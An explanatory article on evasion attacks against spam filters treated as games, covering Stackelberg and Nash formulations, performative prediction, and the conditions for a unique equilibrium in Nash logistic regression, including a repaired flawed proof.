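# Evasion attacks on classifiers as a game, and why the defender may not deploy the most accurate classifier

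## What is an evasion attack, and what makes it a game?

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes an already trained classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. The standard example is a spam filter, which sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. A spammer can evade the filter by padding an advertisement with harmless words until it gets through. Similarly, a card thief can keep each purchase just small enough not to trigger the bank's fraud alarm.

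The defender builds and deploys a classifier, and the attacker alters inputs so that the classifier accepts them. How well each does depends on what the other does, so researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of interdependent decisions, to work out which classifier the defender should deploy.

### What a filter learns, and why it stops working

To build a spam filter, the defender starts with emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. Each email becomes a list of features, for instance one yes-or-no entry for every word in the vocabulary. A learning algorithm then assigns each feature a weight. On a mailing list for linguists, "free" would count towards spam and "syntax" against it. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a new email and blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. A false positive is a legitimate email that the filter blocks, and a false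 negative is a spam email that it lets through.

The usual way to choose the weights is empirical risk minimisation, which looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training emails. An email's loss grows as its score moves further to the wrong side of the threshold. Most versions add a penalty on large weights, which keeps the filter from relying on quirks of the sample.

All this assumes that future emails will follow the same probability distribution as the emails in the training set. If they do, a low average loss on a large sample is good evidence of a low average loss after deployment. The assumption often fails even when nobody is trying to evade the classifier. *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of an image classifier trained on photographs taken in a laboratory with controlled lighting. Spam is a worse case because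 the people who produce the data react to the classifier. According to *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012), spammers design their message templates to get low spam scores from popular filters. The weight on "free" is based on what spammers wrote before this filter existed, and once the filter is running they have a reason to write something else.

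Retraining on newer data does not remove the difficulty, because switching to a new filter also changes the spam it will receive. Some learning methods handle data that drift over time, but Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that these methods do not allow the drift to depend on the classifier itself.

In an evasion attack, the attacker can manipulate only the inputs to a trained classifier, not its training data. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, treats poisoning attacks as a separate type, in which the attacker adds doctored examples to the training data so that training produces a faulty classifier.

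### The parts of a game

In mathematics, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that sets each player's cost for every combination of actions. Some authors use payoffs instead, which are costs with the sign reversed. In spam filtering, the defender's actions are the filters it could deploy, and the attacker's actions are the ways of rewriting a message. A player's best response is the action that minimizes its cost given the other player's action.

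Loiseau teaches the main concepts with a small game between an intruder and a network operator who can pay to monitor the network. He leaves the payoffs as letters. With invented numbers the game looks like this:

| | Defender monitors | Defender does not monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker attacks** | attacker −1, defender +2 | attacker +3, defender −7 |
| **Attacker stays away** | attacker 0, defender −1 | attacker 0, defender 0 |

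In a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The intrusion game is not zero-sum, because monitoring a quiet network gives the defender a payoff of −1 and the attacker a payoff of 0. The natural way to play a zero-sum game is minimax, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. A defender who uses minimax in the intrusion game, and has to pick one of the two columns, will monitor, because the worst payoff from monitoring is −1 and the worst from not monitoring is −7.

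A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other. Two drivers who meet on a road and both keep right are in equilibrium, because neither gains by swerving alone. None of the four cells in the intrusion game is an equilibrium. If the defender monitors, the attacker stays away. Monitoring is then a waste, so the defender stops. The attacker responds by attacking, and the defender starts monitoring again.

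The circle ends only if the players randomise. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as monitoring on three days out of four. If the defender monitors at that rate, an attack earns the attacker ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × 3 = 0 on average, the same as staying away. If the attacker attacks one time in ten, the defender loses 0.7 on average whether it monitors or not. Neither can gain by changing, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Oddly, each player's probabilities depend only on the *other* player's payoffs. A bigger prize for the attacker therefore leads to more monitoring but doesn't change how often the attacker attacks.

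So far neither player has seen the other's move. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits first, and the follower sees this commitment and responds. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader foresees that response. An operator who must publicly announce whether it monitors will announce monitoring and lose 1, because announcing no monitoring invites an attack that causes a loss of 7.

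### The first round: Dalvi and colleagues

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic work on classification against an adaptive opponent. Their defender uses naive Bayes, then the standard method for filtering spam. It scores each word by the logarithm of how many times more probable the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores. An email's gap is its total score minus the blocking threshold, and the filter blocks any email with a positive gap.

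Each change to a message has a cost and lowers the message's total score by a known amount. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that together lower the score by at least the gap. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but rounding the scores to a grid lets dynamic programming solve it quickly enough. The attacker then compares the cost with the value of getting the message delivered. If the cost is higher, as when the changes would stop a spammer's advertisement from selling anything, the attacker sends the message unchanged.

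The defender's reply is to work out what this attacker would do and to correct the probabilities accordingly. Legitimate senders do not disguise their mail, so the probability of a message *x′* among legitimate mail stays as it was. Among spam it becomes

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all original messages x that the attacker would turn into x′.

A message full of reassuring words that sits just under the old threshold now looks suspicious, because spammers would disguise many ordinary spams in exactly that way. Conversely, a message that looks like spam is probably legitimate if a spammer could easily have disguised it, because a spammer of this kind would not have sent it unchanged.

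One dataset in their tests, Ling-Spam, holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the plain filter missed 94 spams when nobody attacked and all 481 when the attacker could add up to 20 words to each message. The filter that anticipated this attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. The gain was smaller when the attacker could only replace words with synonyms. In that case the plain filter missed 408 spams and the filter that anticipated the attack missed 164.

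These figures overstate the defender's success, though. The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs, and the attacker in the test optimised against the plain filter, not the one it faced. An attacker who found out about the new filter would have a reason to change its disguise, and the method doesn't predict where this cycle of adaptation would end.

Dalvi and colleagues stated, without printing the proof, that a Nash equilibrium always exists in the special case where every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible. Computing it would require the exact probability of every possible message. They left the existence and form of equilibria in the general case as an open question, partly because there are so many actions, since only ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible messages and 2 to the power of 1,024 possible classifiers. They also doubted that real spammers play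 optimally, as equilibrium reasoning assumes they do.

They let the game run for more rounds, with an attacker who modelled each new filter as naive Bayes, and it never settled. The attacker pads its spam with the words most typical of legitimate mail. The next filter, trained on that spam, stops treating those words as evidence that a message is legitimate, so the attacker drops them. A round later, the words count as evidence of legitimacy again. The defender's average payoff alternated between two values, much as the players in the intrusion game cycle around the table.

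### Preparing for the worst

One way out of the circle is to stop predicting the attacker and prepare for the most damaging thing it could do. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, took this route with a simple kind of damage: somebody deletes up to *K* features from each input, that is, sets them to zero. They started from the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. It assigns each feature *j* a weight *w_j* and charges a loss whenever an example fails to clear the boundary on the correct side by a margin of 1. With the label *y* equal to +1 or −1, feature *j* contributes *y·w_j·x_j* to that margin. The worst deletion therefore removes the *K* largest contributions. If *s* is their sum, the loss after deletion is

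max(0, 1 − y·(w·x) + s),

and the defender chooses the weights that minimise the total of these losses plus the usual penalty on large weights. The result is a quadratic programme, a type of problem that solvers handle efficiently. A filter with most of its weight on two or three telling words has a large *s* and does badly by this measure, so the method spreads the weight over many words.

On a public set of 4,601 emails, with 50 used for training, this classifier made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine at the various deletion levels, and even when nothing was deleted. Globerson and Roweis suspect that the ordinary machine overfitted the small sample or that the data shifted even without deletions. On mail from one author's inbox, the advantage lasted up to about 20 deleted words. Beyond that, both methods' error rates rose to that of a filter that gives every email the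 same label.

*Convex Learning with Invariances*, by Teo, Globerson and colleagues, extended the idea from deletion to any set of changes that keep the true label the same, provided that one can compute the worst change for a given message. Writing "V1agra" for "Viagra" is one such change. The set needs limits, since a substitution and an insertion together can turn "Viagra" into "diagram". In their spam test, the imagined adversary could scale the counts of a limited number of words up or down, which includes deleting them. On 7,500 test emails, accuracy was 74.75% for the ordinary classifier, 81.73% for the one trained against deletion, and 83.71% for the one trained against scaling. The gain of seven to nine points shows that worst-case training helps when test mail differs from training mail. Because they did not simulate an attacker, it does not show how well such training works against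 someone trying to evade the filter.

### A fraudster is not the defender's mirror image

Worst-case training treats the contest as zero-sum. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, dropped that assumption and studied games whose costs are "not necessarily antagonistic". They explain why in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011). A fraudster with stolen account details wants to make as much money from them as possible, while the email provider wants to catch nearly all spam with almost no false positives. These aims conflict but are not exact opposites, so a defender who plays minimax may be making "overly pessimistic" assumptions and end up with a worse filter.

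The deletion game is pessimistic because its adversary can make changes that no spammer would benefit from. The deletions that hurt the filter most may remove every word that identifies an email as spam, including the words that sell the product. The adversary also deletes words from *legitimate* emails to get them blocked, which would hurt the provider badly but gain a spammer nothing. The 2004 model was more realistic in this respect, because its attacker lost utility with every change, could not alter legitimate emails and gained nothing from false positives.

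Brückner and Scheffer replace the attacker with a data generator, a single player who represents all senders of email, both honest and abusive. Honest senders and the email provider both want honest mail delivered, so the data generator's interests partly overlap with the defender's. The data generator also has a transformation cost, a penalty that grows with the distance between the old data and the new.

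Minimax still has the advantage that it assumes only a limit on what the attacker can do. Within that limit, its guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants. A defender who doesn't plan for the worst case must instead assume a cost function for the attacker and trust that the attacker acts on it. Brückner and Scheffer concede that if the defender plays its part of a Nash equilibrium and the attacker deviates, both may do arbitrarily badly.

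The game also needs an order of moves. In the 2009 and 2012 papers, both players move at the same time, while in the 2011 paper the defender commits first. Which order fits a given spam filter depends largely on whether spammers can probe the filter before they send.

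## Why might the best classifier to deploy not be the most accurate one?

The spam filter that makes the fewest errors on past email may not be the best one to deploy, because spammers react to the filter they face. The invented example below illustrates this.

### A filter with a single threshold

Suppose half of all emails are legitimate, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half are spam, with scores spread evenly between 10 and 14. The defender chooses only a threshold, and the filter blocks every email that scores above it. A spammer gains 2 if an email gets through and loses 1 for each point they take off its score, because a toned-down advertisement sells less. Spammers know the threshold, and honest senders never change what they write.

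A threshold of 10 makes no errors on clean data. But once the filter is running, a spammer whose email scores 11 can pay 1 to lower the score to 10 and gain 2. This is profitable for all spam that scores below 12, so spammers lower the scores of half the spam to 10. That half gets through, and the filter misclassifies 25% of all mail.

A threshold of 8 is less accurate on clean data, because it blocks the fifth of legitimate mail that scores between 8 and 10. That is 10% of all mail, so the filter is 90% accurate. But the spammer would now have to lower the score of even the lowest-scoring spam by 2 units, which would bring no net gain. The spammer therefore has no reason to attack, and the error stays at 10%.

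No other fixed threshold does better. If the defender starts at 10 and goes one unit lower, the filter blocks another 10% of legitimate mail and stops another 25% of spam. With equal amounts of both, that is a good trade, and it stays good until the threshold reaches 8 and there are no attacks left to stop. Going lower still only blocks more legitimate mail. For a threshold *t* between 8 and 10, the error is

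(10 − t)/20 + (t − 8)/8,

where the first term is the legitimate mail that the filter blocks and the second is the disguised spam that it lets through.

This sum counts both kinds of error equally. If blocking a legitimate email did more than 2.5 times as much harm as letting a spam through, each step down would do more harm than it prevented, and 10 would be the best threshold. Brückner and Scheffer note that handling legitimate mail correctly can be business-critical for an email provider, while a missed spam mainly uses up storage and processing. A real provider might therefore be right to tolerate some attacks.

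### What happens when the defender refits

With the threshold at 8, incoming mail looks exactly like the clean data. All the spam scores at least 10 because nobody has disguised it. An analyst who refits the filter to this mail will find that a threshold of 10 would have removed every false positive without letting any spam through. If the defender then raises the threshold to 10, spammers will start disguising their mail again.

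The table gives the error of three thresholds on the mail that arrives after spammers have adapted to each of them.

| Spammers have adapted to | Error of threshold 8 | Error of threshold 9 | Error of threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 8** | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| **Threshold 9** | 10% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| **Threshold 10** | 10% | 5% | 25% |

An analyst who refits the classifier compares error rates within one row, because the mail has already arrived and only the threshold can change. Once spammers adapt to the chosen threshold, the defender's error rate is the one on the diagonal, which is 10%, 17.5% or 25% depending on the threshold.

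Suppose the defender keeps refitting and spammers adapt each time before the next refit. After the threshold returns to 10, a quarter of all mail is spam with a score of exactly 10. The next refit puts the threshold just below that, for example at 9.9, and catches all of this spam while blocking very little legitimate mail. Spammers then lower their scores to 9.9, the defender lowers the threshold to 9.8, and so on. Each step blocks more legitimate mail and catches less disguised spam, because fewer spammers find it worthwhile to lower their scores further. At about 8.6, letting the remaining disguised spam through causes fewer errors than lowering the threshold again to block it. The refit then puts the threshold back at 10, and the cycle starts again. The error after spammers have adapted stays between roughly 14% and 25%, so this defender always does worse than one who keeps the threshold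 at 8.

For the same reason, no fixed threshold can be part of a Nash equilibrium. If the threshold is 8 or lower, no spammer disguises anything, and the defender would do better with 10. If it is between 8 and 14, some spam is exactly at the threshold, and the defender would do better by lowering it slightly. If it is 14 or higher, the filter blocks nothing, and the defender would do better with 10. Only a threshold chosen at random can be part of an equilibrium here, as in the intrusion game.

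### What "most accurate" can mean

The question is puzzling partly because accuracy depends on the data used to measure it. "Accurate" usually means accurate on clean data, which is what empirical risk minimisation aims for. In the example, that gives a threshold of 10.

Another option is to look for the classifier that is most accurate on the data that arrive while it is running. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such a classifier performatively stable in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it changes the thing it predicts. A stable classifier needs no refitting, because a refit would return the same classifier. No threshold in the table is stable, because none has the lowest error in its own row.

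A Nash defender deploys a classifier of this stable kind. In the equilibrium that Brückner and colleagues define, the defender's weights minimise its loss on the transformed data, and the transformation is the data generator's best response to those weights. The Nash classifier is therefore the most accurate one on the transformed data, except that the defender minimises a smooth loss plus a penalty on large weights, not the number of errors. It may still be less accurate on clean email than an ordinary classifier.

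Worst-case accuracy is different again, because it depends on the limit the defender assumes for the attacker. If the defender prepares for any spam to come down by up to 4 units, whether or not the spammer would gain from it, the best threshold is 6, which blocks 40% of legitimate mail. If the limit is 2 units, the largest reduction any spammer would find worthwhile, the best threshold is 8.

A defender who commits first may maximise none of these. Threshold 8 loses to threshold 10 on clean data and also on the mail that arrives while 8 is running, and it loses to threshold 6 against the 4-unit worst case. It wins only when one judges each threshold by the mail that spammers send in response to *that* threshold, which means comparing figures down the diagonal. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative optimality and put the difference as follows. Let L(θ, θ′) be the average loss of classifier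 θ′ on the data that arrive while classifier θ is running. Then

- θ is stable if no θ′ makes L(θ, θ′) smaller than L(θ, θ);
- θ is optimal if no θ′ makes L(θ′, θ′) smaller than L(θ, θ).

When the data come from people who best-respond to the classifier, the optimal classifier is the defender's choice in the Stackelberg equilibrium. No single dataset is enough to find it, because each candidate classifier has to be judged on the data people would produce in response to it.

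Perdomo and colleagues give an even smaller example. A number θ between 0 and 1 predicts an outcome, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Repeatedly refitting θ to the latest outcome makes it alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and the loss is 1 each time the outcome reacts. The best choice is θ = ½, with a loss of ¼. But anyone who looked at the data after deploying ½ would see only zeros and conclude that θ should be 0.

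### How much a defender loses by refitting

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a unique stable classifier, instead of cycling, if the data react weakly enough compared with the curvature of the loss. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε bounds how far the data move for each unit of change in the classifier's parameters, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β bounds how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The stable and optimal classifiers are then at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. If people hardly react to the classifier, a defender who refits a few times therefore ends up close to the best choice. The theorem does not cover the threshold example because the loss there is the number of errors, which jumps whenever an email's score crosses the threshold.

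Convergence alone does not guarantee a good result, however. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, study a defender who predicts a quantity with a single number θ. Each unit of θ raises the average of the quantity by μ and its spread by σ. If only the average reacts, refitting finds the best θ. If the spread reacts too, the loss where refitting settles is larger than the lowest possible loss by a factor of

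1 + σ²/(1 − μ)².

When μ and σ are both 0.5, the loss is twice what it could be. Each refit moves θ to the centre of the latest data and treats the spread as fixed, although a different θ would have reduced it. Kabra and Patel show that a penalty on large θ can correct this, but the right penalty size depends on how the data change with θ, which the defender doesn't know. Their results are for regression, and they leave classification as an open problem.

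Economists have a general explanation for why committing helps. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) considers a decision-maker who wants to match a decision to a hidden quality, such as a website's relevance to a search. The decision-maker sees only a signal of that quality, which people can inflate, some better than others. The more weight the decision puts on the signal, the more people inflate it and the less it reveals about the hidden quality.

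The decision-maker's total loss is the loss from information missing from the signal plus the loss from mistakes in using the signal. A stable rule minimizes the second part, so reducing the weight slightly barely increases it. The same reduction leads to less inflation, which lowers the first part by more. In the model, some reduction in the weight therefore always lowers the total loss.

In Frankel and Kartik's illustrative example, a naive rule gives the signal a weight of 1, the stable rule gives it 0.7, and the best rule to commit to gives it 0.6. But an analyst who fits a new rule to data collected under the 0.6 rule would get a weight of 0.75, because people inflate the signal less under that rule and so the signal is more informative. The analyst would then recommend a heavier weight, just as someone refitting the classifier in the spam example would recommend a higher threshold.

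They also distinguish between a decision-maker whose rule changes how people behave and one among many competitors. A single bank that used credit data less than its rivals would lose business to them and have little effect on how people manage their credit scores. The same is probably true of a small email provider. If spammers write their templates to get past the filters of much larger providers, a strict threshold makes the small provider block more legitimate mail without deterring spammers.

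Refitting is harmful when spammers adapt between refits. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, describe the opposite case, in which the provider retrains its filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week. For most of the week, the spammers face a filter that has already adjusted to them, so they have to plan for its reaction, which in effect makes them the leaders of the Stackelberg game. In a model with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, Zrnic and colleagues show that both sides prefer the spammers to lead.

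The threshold example gives the same result if all spammers act together. Because the next refit would catch any large group of emails with the same score, their best plan is to disguise only a seventh of their spam and spread it thinly over scores from about 8.6 to 10. A lower threshold would then block at least as much legitimate mail as spam, so the refitted threshold stays at 10. The error is about 7%, compared with 10% for the defender who commits to 8. The spammers also do better, since they would gain nothing at threshold 8. But they would all have to stick to the plan, even though each could save money by lowering its spam scores only to 10.

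### Deterrence leaves no trace in the traffic

A defender who relies on deterrence will find that choice hard to justify from the filter's own records. With the threshold at 8, the logs contain many legitimate emails that the filter blocked but none of the attacks it deterred. Testing the filter on a random sample of recent mail doesn't help, because spammers had already adapted to the strict filter when that mail was sent.

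Medicine has a similar problem. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses QRISK3, a score that estimates a patient's risk of thromboembolic disease from age, blood pressure and other data. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe drugs that lower the risk. If statisticians then refit the score to the records of these patients, they will underestimate how dangerous high blood pressure is, and the error will be larger the better the drugs work.

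Their remedy is a holdout set, a group of patients for whom doctors do not calculate the score. Statisticians fit the next version of the score using only this group's data. Its members lose the benefit of the score, which is an ethical drawback, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives give everybody inaccurate scores. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), which proposed the holdout set, observed that a random group also works like a clinical trial of the score.

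An email provider can't copy this directly. A patient's risk depends on that patient's own treatment, whereas spammers respond to the filter on most of the mailboxes they write to. If the provider relaxed the filter for one mailbox in a hundred, chosen at random, spammers would have little reason to change their templates. The relaxed mailboxes would receive the same undisguised spam as the others, and the provider would wrongly conclude that its strict filter deters nobody.

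To observe deterrence, the provider would have to relax the filter for a group that spammers can recognise and find worth attacking separately. It could pick some of its domains at random and raise the threshold from 8 to 10 for every address there. If its spammers behaved as in the threshold example, spam with scores of exactly 10 would begin to arrive at those domains only. But the test would raise the error at the chosen domains from 10% to 25%. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, since spammers may not have noticed the change yet.

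Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran an experiment on how people react to a decision rule. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some lenders do to set credit limits. First they offered randomly assigned payments for changing particular habits, such as making more calls in a week, and estimated from the responses how hard each habit is to fake. Outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. They then built rules that took this difficulty into account. These rules fit the original data less well, but fit better after people had reacted.

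To test the rules, Björkegren and colleagues promised participants money if the app classified them as, say, high earners. The rules that anticipated manipulation were more accurate than standard ones. When participants learned how the rule worked, the standard rules' performance fell by 23% on average, while the new rules reduced this loss to about 8%. The researchers believed this was the first field test of such a method. Their design depended on paying people to reveal how hard they find manipulation. A provider can't recruit spammers for that, and would have to infer how hard they find it from how they respond when the filter changes.

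## When does the simultaneous-move game have a single solution?

In the simultaneous-move game, the defender chooses a filter without seeing how senders will write, and senders write without seeing the filter. *Prediction Games* (Brückner, 2012) gives the example of an email provider that filters its own customers' outgoing mail. Neither side has much time to correct a mistake. A spammer who guesses the filter wrongly will probably lose the account, and if the provider guesses wrongly, other providers may block its server.

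A defender in this position can use its strategy from a Nash equilibrium, but this determines which filter to deploy only if the game has exactly one equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues prove that it does if the two players' losses are smooth, convex and equally curved, and if the penalties on large weights and on large changes to the data are together strong enough.

### The two cost functions

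The game starts from *n* training emails. Email *i* has a feature vector *x_i* and a label *y_i*, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The defender chooses a weight vector *w*, and the filter blocks an email if its score *w·x* is positive. The data generator chooses a new version *x_i′* of each training email but cannot change its label.

The rewritten training emails are not the emails that the filter will receive later. Each player's true cost depends on the distribution of future mail, which nobody knows at training time. Brückner and colleagues therefore estimate it from the training emails, rewritten as the data generator would rewrite them. The defender's cost is

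C_D = sum of a_i · ℓ_D(w·x_i′, y_i) + (ρ_D/2) · ‖w‖²,

and the data generator's cost is

C_G = sum of b_i · ℓ_G(w·x_i′, y_i) + (ρ_G/2n) · sum of ‖x_i′ − x_i‖².

Each cost is the sum of a weighted loss and a penalty. The weights *a_i* and *b_i* are positive, add up to 1 for each player, and let an email matter more to one player than to the other. The defender's penalty increases with the size of the classifier weights, and the data generator's penalty increases with the squared distance between the old emails and the new ones. The regularisation parameters ρ_D and ρ_G determine how heavily these penalties count.

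The data generator's loss grows with an email's score, whether the email is spam or legitimate, because honest and abusive senders both want their mail delivered. In Nash logistic regression, the simpler of the two classifiers that Brückner and colleagues derive, both players use the logistic loss. For an email with score *z*, the data generator's loss is log(1 + e^z). The defender's loss is also log(1 + e^z) if the email is legitimate, but log(1 + e^(−z)) if it is spam.

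With equal weights, setting the slope of C_G to zero gives the data generator's best response:

x_i′ = x_i − (p_i/ρ_G) · w,

where *p_i* = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x_i′)) is the spam probability that the filter assigns to the rewritten email. Every email moves directly against the filter's weights, and it moves further if the filter finds it more suspicious. If ‖w‖² equals ρ_G, for example, a spam that used to score 2 drops to about 1.23, while a legitimate email that used to score −2 drops only to about −2.11. So the model lets the data generator rewrite honest mail but gives it little reason to do so.

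The squared distance is a crude measure of how much a change hurts the attacker. As Brückner points out, it gives all changes of the same length the same penalty, whatever their direction. In this model, a spammer incurs the same penalty for removing the name of the product as for removing a filler word.

### Why two equilibria are a problem

Brückner and colleagues list four conditions under which it is rational to play a Nash equilibrium: both players move at the same time, both know both cost functions and all available actions, both minimise their own cost, and the game has only one equilibrium. Showing that the game has only one equilibrium does not establish that real senders and providers know each other's costs.

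An invented game with a single legitimate email shows what can go wrong when a game has several solutions. The email has one feature, which can be positive or negative and starts at 0. Both players use the logistic loss, and both regularisation parameters are ¼. Because the email is legitimate, the defender and the sender both want it to get a low score.

This game has three equilibria. In the first, the defender chooses a weight of 1.05 and the sender moves the feature to −1.05. In the second, the signs are reversed. In both, the score is −1.10, each player's cost is about 0.425, and neither player can lower their cost by changing only their own choice. In the third, both stay at 0, and each player's cost is 0.69.

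Now suppose the defender plays its part of the first equilibrium and the sender plays its part of the second. The score is then +1.10, the filter blocks an email that both wanted delivered, and each player's cost rises to 1.52. As the penalties shrink, both players choose more extreme actions and the cost of a mismatch grows without limit. Brückner and colleagues warn that players who aim at different equilibria may both do arbitrarily badly in this way.

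### A flawed proof and its repair

In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer announced conditions under which the game has a unique equilibrium. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found a flaw in the proof in 2010, according to a 2011 preprint by Brückner and colleagues. Kanzow became a co-author of the 2012 paper, which explains the error and proves a revised theorem.

The proof concerned the pseudo-Jacobian *J*, a matrix that describes how the slope of each player's cost changes when either player changes its action. The equilibrium is unique if *J* is positive definite everywhere, which means that v·Jv is positive for every nonzero vector *v*. Brückner and Scheffer split the matrix into two parts, showed that all the eigenvalues of each part have positive real parts, and concluded that the same holds for the sum.

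Two matrices can each have only positive eigenvalues while their sum has a negative one. The matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (3, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue. Their sum has rows (2, 3) and (3, 2), and its eigenvalues are 5 and −1.

A second gap was that even if all eigenvalues of the sum were positive, the matrix might not be positive definite, because a pseudo-Jacobian is generally not symmetric. For instance, the only eigenvalue of the first matrix in the example is positive, but v·Jv = −1 when v = (1, −1).

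Because the proof was flawed, nobody had yet shown when the defender could count on a single equilibrium, though the conclusion might still have been true. The 2012 theorem has different conditions, and its proof uses positive definiteness throughout.

### Why an equilibrium exists at all

Before asking whether there is only one equilibrium, Brückner and colleagues show that there is at least one. They make three assumptions:

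- The losses are convex functions of the score and have continuous second derivatives.
- The penalties also have continuous second derivatives and are strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount.
- Each player chooses from a set of actions that is convex and compact. A compact set, in this setting, is one that is bounded and includes its own boundary.

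Convex losses and strongly convex penalties give each player exactly one best response, which changes continuously with the other player's action. Because the action sets are bounded, the players cannot escalate forever. The map from each pair of actions to the pair of best responses is continuous and takes a compact convex set into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it therefore leaves at least one pair unchanged, and that pair is a Nash equilibrium.

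Most of these assumptions are easy to satisfy. Standard penalties, such as the squared length of *w*, are strongly convex, and the bounds on the actions can be made wide enough not to restrict the players in practice.

Convex action sets are less natural for text. If an email with the word "free" and the same email without it are both allowed, a convex set must also contain an email with half of the word. Brückner and colleagues accept this approximation, but they expect the resulting filter to be more defensive than it should be, because the data generator has more options than real senders do. They still expect it to be less defensive than a filter built for the worst case.

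### Why there is only one

The first additional condition for uniqueness is that the two losses have equal second derivatives at every score and for both labels. The losses can then differ only by a linear function of the score. The logistic losses meet this condition because they are identical for legitimate mail, and for spam the data generator's loss equals the defender's loss plus the score *z*.

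Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature a "crucial restriction". For example, it rules out a defender with a logistic loss facing a data generator whose loss has a quite different shape. But it does not make the game zero-sum, since the players may still attach different weights to the same email.

The second condition sets a lower limit on the product of the two regularisation parameters:

ρ_D · ρ_G > τ² · (sum of a_i · b_i) / (λ_D · λ_G).

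Here λ_D and λ_G are the smallest curvatures of the two penalties before multiplying by ρ_D and ρ_G. The constant τ is the upper limit, over all possible emails and both labels, of half the absolute value of the sum of the two losses' slopes at a given score.

This τ shows which emails could allow more than one solution. For spam, the defender's loss falls as the score rises while the data generator's loss increases, so the slopes partly cancel. With logistic losses, half their sum lies between −½ and ½. For legitimate mail, both losses increase with the score, so the slopes reinforce each other and half their sum can come close to 1. The main threat to uniqueness in these games therefore arises when the players agree. If both want a low score, they may have several ways to reach it and no way to coordinate on one, as in the game with a single email.

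Strong penalties help make the solution unique because they weaken each player's reaction to the other. In the single-email game, the defender only wants a large positive weight if the feature is well below 0, and the sender only moves the feature that far if the weight is large. When the penalties are strong, each reaction is smaller than the one that prompted it, so a large weight and a large shift in the feature cannot sustain each other. Perdomo and colleagues' condition for repeated refitting to converge similarly limits how strongly the data change in response to the classifier.

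A third condition is that either both players give every email the same weight, or the cost of changing one email does not depend on how the data generator changes the others. The squared-distance penalty satisfies the second option, so the weights *a_i* and *b_i* can differ freely.

### How the proof works

Brückner and colleagues first split the data generator into *n* players, one for each email, who all have the same cost function C_G. This doesn't change the equilibria, because each email can vary independently of the others, but it lets them scale the slopes for each email separately.

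They then take the slope of each player's cost with respect to that player's own action and collect these slopes into one vector *g*. They multiply the part for email *i* by a_i/b_i. The vector *g* is called a pseudo-gradient because its parts come from different cost functions. Its derivative is the pseudo-Jacobian.

A theorem that J. Ben Rosen published in 1965 connects this vector to uniqueness. Suppose that for any two different combinations of actions *u* and *v*,

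(g(u) − g(v)) · (u − v) > 0.

Then the game cannot have two equilibria. If *u* and *v* were both equilibria, no player at *u* could lower its cost by moving towards *v*, so g(u)·(v − u) is at least 0. Likewise, g(v)·(u − v) is at least 0. Adding the two gives (g(u) − g(v))·(u − v) ≤ 0, which contradicts the inequality above.

The inequality holds whenever the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite everywhere. To check this condition, Brückner and colleagues split the matrix into three parts. The first contains the curvature of the losses, and it is symmetric because of equal curvature and the scaling by a_i/b_i. Multiplying it by any vector on both sides gives a weighted sum of squares, which cannot be negative. This step requires equal curvature.

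The second part contains the minimum curvature of the penalties on its diagonal and the slopes of the losses elsewhere. For a single email with one feature, symmetrising and rescaling it gives a matrix with rows (2ρ_D·λ_D, s) and (s, 2ρ_G·λ_G), where *s* is the weighted sum of the two slopes. This matrix is positive definite exactly when 4·ρ_D·λ_D·ρ_G·λ_G is larger than *s*², so the theorem limits the product of the two parameters and not each one separately.

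The third part is the curvature of the penalties that remains after subtracting the minimum, and it cannot be negative either. The three parts can be added because, unlike the eigenvalues in the 2009 proof, their products v·Jv sum to the product for the whole matrix.

### Nash logistic regression

For Nash logistic regression the condition becomes short. The minimum curvature is 1 for the defender's penalty and 1/n for the data generator's, and τ is less than 1. If all emails have equal weight, the sum of a_i · b_i is 1/n. The *n*'s cancel, and a unique equilibrium exists if

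ρ_D ≥ 1/ρ_G.

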